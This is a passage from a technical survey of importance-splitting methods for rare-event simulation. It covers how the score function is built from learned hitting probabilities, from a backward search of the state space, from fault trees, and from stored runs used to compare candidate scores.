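The method assumes that strong agents fail in the same situations as weak ones. A kind of failure that appears only in a highly trained agent, for example because it drives faster, would be missing from the training data. *SCARCE* has the same problem with new attack styles.

### Fitting the hitting probability

In path problems, the ideal score is the hitting probability, and physicists have estimated it from simulated trajectories. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) uses the analogue Markov chain, which finds the most similar states to a given state in the recorded trajectories, called its analogues. The method assumes that the system will next do what it did after one of these analogues, chosen at random. A state's hitting probability is then the average of the hitting probabilities of its analogues' next states. If three analogues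 led to states with hitting probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.05, the estimate is 0.02.

Writing this equation for every recorded state, with the value fixed at 1 for failures and 0 for safe states, gives a system of linear equations that a computer can solve. During a splitting run, a new state gets its score from its own analogues.

On the two systems in the paper, a score learned from data with only a few transitions to the rare event was very efficient and gave much more precise results than a score designed by hand. The chain can make good use of few failures because it joins pieces of different trajectories. If one trajectory covers the first half of a route and another the second half, the chain can follow the whole route. This works only if similar states behave alike, and in systems with many variables even the nearest recorded state may be far away.

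A splitting run produces many new trajectories that reach failure, so a user can refit the hitting probability to them and run again with the better score. But if the run found only one route to failure, its data will mostly describe that route. Each refit then sends more particles along it, and a typical estimate of the failure probability can be too low.

Lucente, Duffner and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning of committor functions for predicting high impact climate events*, use machine learning to estimate the same function for forecasting. The hitting probability is useful in itself there because it gives the chance that a damaging event will follow from the current state of the climate.

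### Searching backwards from failure

A program can derive a score from a complete description of the system, without any examples. The method in *Rare Event Simulation with Fully Automated Importance Splitting* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2015) searches backwards from the failure states. It marks every state that can reach failure in one step, then every state that needs two, and so on until it reaches the starting state. A state's score is the starting state's distance from failure minus its own distance.

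One example is a two-queue network that fails when the second queue holds ten customers. It starts with the first queue empty and one customer in the second. Nine more customers must each arrive and then move to the second queue, so the starting state is 18 steps from failure.

| Customers in first queue | Customers in second queue | Steps to failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
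| 0 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 12 |

This score rises as the first queue fills up, unlike the natural score, which is the length of the second queue. In the tests by L'Ecuyer and colleagues, a score based on the smallest number of steps to overflow also had a lower variance than the natural score.

Budde and colleagues measured the time needed to reach a given precision with each score. For a two-queue network with an overflow probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, estimation took about three minutes with the derived score, three to seven with the natural score, and nearly two hours with plain sampling. For an overflow probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, it took about 47 minutes with either score.

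The gain was larger for two queues that share one server, with a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻⁷. The derived score took 11 to 17 seconds, while two hand-designed scores took about 25 minutes, no better than plain sampling. Hand-designed scores were sometimes faster when the target was the long-run share of time spent in a rare state. In one such test, the natural hand-designed score took three minutes and the derived score took more than half an hour.

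The search counts the steps to failure without accounting for their probability. A state one step from failure scores higher than a state four steps away, even if the single step has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each of the four has a probability of 0.1, which makes the more distant state 100 times as likely to fail by its route. The search also requires every state to fit in memory. If most states connect directly to most others, the search is slow and all the distances are short, so there are few different scores. In one such case, deriving the score took longer than plain simulation.

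In *Better Automated Importance Splitting for Transient Rare Events*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2017) avoid storing every state by searching each component of the system separately and adding up the distances. Two components with 1,000 states each require 2,000 stored distances instead of a million. But the resulting score ignores how the components interact, and the paper gives no guarantee that the score will perform well.

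The sum can also be misleading. Suppose a system fails when either of two queues reaches ten customers. With nine customers in one queue and none in the other, the system is one step from failure, and the distances add up to 11. With six in each, it is four steps away, but the sum is only 8. Replacing the sum with another operation can fix such cases, but the user has to notice the problem.

### Scores from fault trees

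A fault tree is a diagram of how the failures of individual parts combine into the failure of a whole system. In *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019) compute a score for each node of the tree, starting with the parts at the bottom. A part scores 1 if it has failed and 0 if it works. Each gate's score then combines the scores of its inputs.

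| Gate | Fails when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all inputs have failed | sum of the inputs' scores |
| OR | any input has failed | largest of the inputs' scores |
| k out of m | at least k inputs have failed | sum of the k largest scores |
| Priority AND | both inputs have failed, the left one first | left score, plus the right score if the left input failed first and minus it otherwise |

The method divides each score by its highest possible value before combining them. Suppose one input of an AND gate has a maximum score of 2 and the other has a maximum of 6. Without the division, a half-failed first input would add 1 and a half-failed second input would add 3, although the system is equally close to failure in both cases. With it, each adds 0.5.

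The AND rule adds the two values, whereas signal temporal logic takes the smaller one. If a system fails only when two parts are down, the minimum is the same whether one part has failed or none. The sum increases after the first failure, so splitting can copy the particles in which one part has already failed.

Budde and colleagues tested the score on 26 trees whose parts have many kinds of failure and repair times. The largest tree has 42 nodes and about 7 × 10⁷³ states, too many to search exhaustively. They gave each method the same computing time and compared the widths of the 95% confidence intervals. The table shows the results for one family of trees, with ten runs per entry. The probability is the share of time the system is out of service.

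| Probability | Time per run | Plain sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 minutes | width 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | width 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 minutes | width 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ | width 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 hours | no run gave an interval | width 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, from 5 of 10 runs |

Splitting also gave the narrowest intervals for the most reliable version of every other system. However, these tests compared splitting only with plain sampling, so they do not show whether a hand-made score would do better. The score also counts every failed part equally, regardless of how often it fails. Pilot simulations adjust the levels to the actual failure rates, but they cannot change how the score ranks the states.

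### Testing other scores with one run

Comparing several candidate scores by running each one repeatedly takes a lot of computation. Cérou, Martel and Rousset (2022), in *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting*, suggest using a single run to predict the variance that other scores would give.

Their suggestion builds on the variance formula for path problems. For a large number of particles N, the formula can be written as

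N × relative variance = Λ + 2 ∫₀^Λ c(t)² dt, with Λ = −ln p.

Here t labels the level that a trajectory reaches with probability e^(−t). Trajectories first cross that level in different states, and c(t) is the standard deviation of those states' hitting probabilities divided by their mean. With the ideal score, c(t) is always zero and only Λ remains. If c(t) is 1 at every level, the total for p = 10⁻⁶ rises from 13.8 to 41.4, and the relative error with 10,000 particles rises from 3.7% to 6.4%.

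The score affects this formula only by determining where trajectories cross each level. A stored run therefore contains enough information to evaluate a different score:

1. Run splitting with any reasonable score, and keep every trajectory with its weight, including the ones the algorithm discards.
2. Estimate the hitting probability of the states that the run visited, using the share of each state's descendants that reached failure.
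3. For each candidate score, find the states in which the stored trajectories would first have crossed each of its levels.
4. Compute c(t) from the hitting probabilities of those states, and add up the formula.

Suppose that at one level of candidate A, 1% of the crossing states have a hitting probability of 0.8 and the rest have 0.002, so c² is about 63. At the corresponding level of candidate B, the hitting probabilities are spread evenly between 0.005 and 0.015, so c² is about 0.08. If these values held over one unit of t, they would add about 126 to the total for A and less than 0.2 for B.

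The calculation is simpler when the random noise in the system is small, because a single worst level then dominates the variance. Cérou and colleagues prove that a score avoids exponential growth in the variance if, at every level, the easiest state to reach from the start is also the one from which failure is easiest to reach. This condition is weaker than Dean and Dupuis's subsolution condition because it covers only paths that begin at the starting state or end in failure, rather than paths between all pairs of states. A user could therefore improve a score by correcting its worst level, without fitting the hitting probability everywhere.

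Cérou and colleagues leave all of this for future work. The method's weakness is that most of the variance comes from a few trajectories that cross a level at a point where failure is unusually likely, and a single run may contain none of them. If the first run misses a route to failure, the estimated hitting probabilities along that route are zero. A candidate score that would also miss the route can then appear to have a low variance.

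They suggest running a separate simulation to look for these lucky trajectories. In the small-noise limit, the loss at the worst level is related to the probability that a splitting run with only two particles succeeds within one iteration. Such a success is itself a rare event, so a second rare-event simulation could estimate its probability.

A user would evaluate the candidate scores on the stored trajectories and start a new run with the one that has the lowest predicted variance. The user can then compare the candidates again on the new trajectories. Each run uses a score chosen before it starts, so its estimate remains correct on average even if the predicted variance was wrong.
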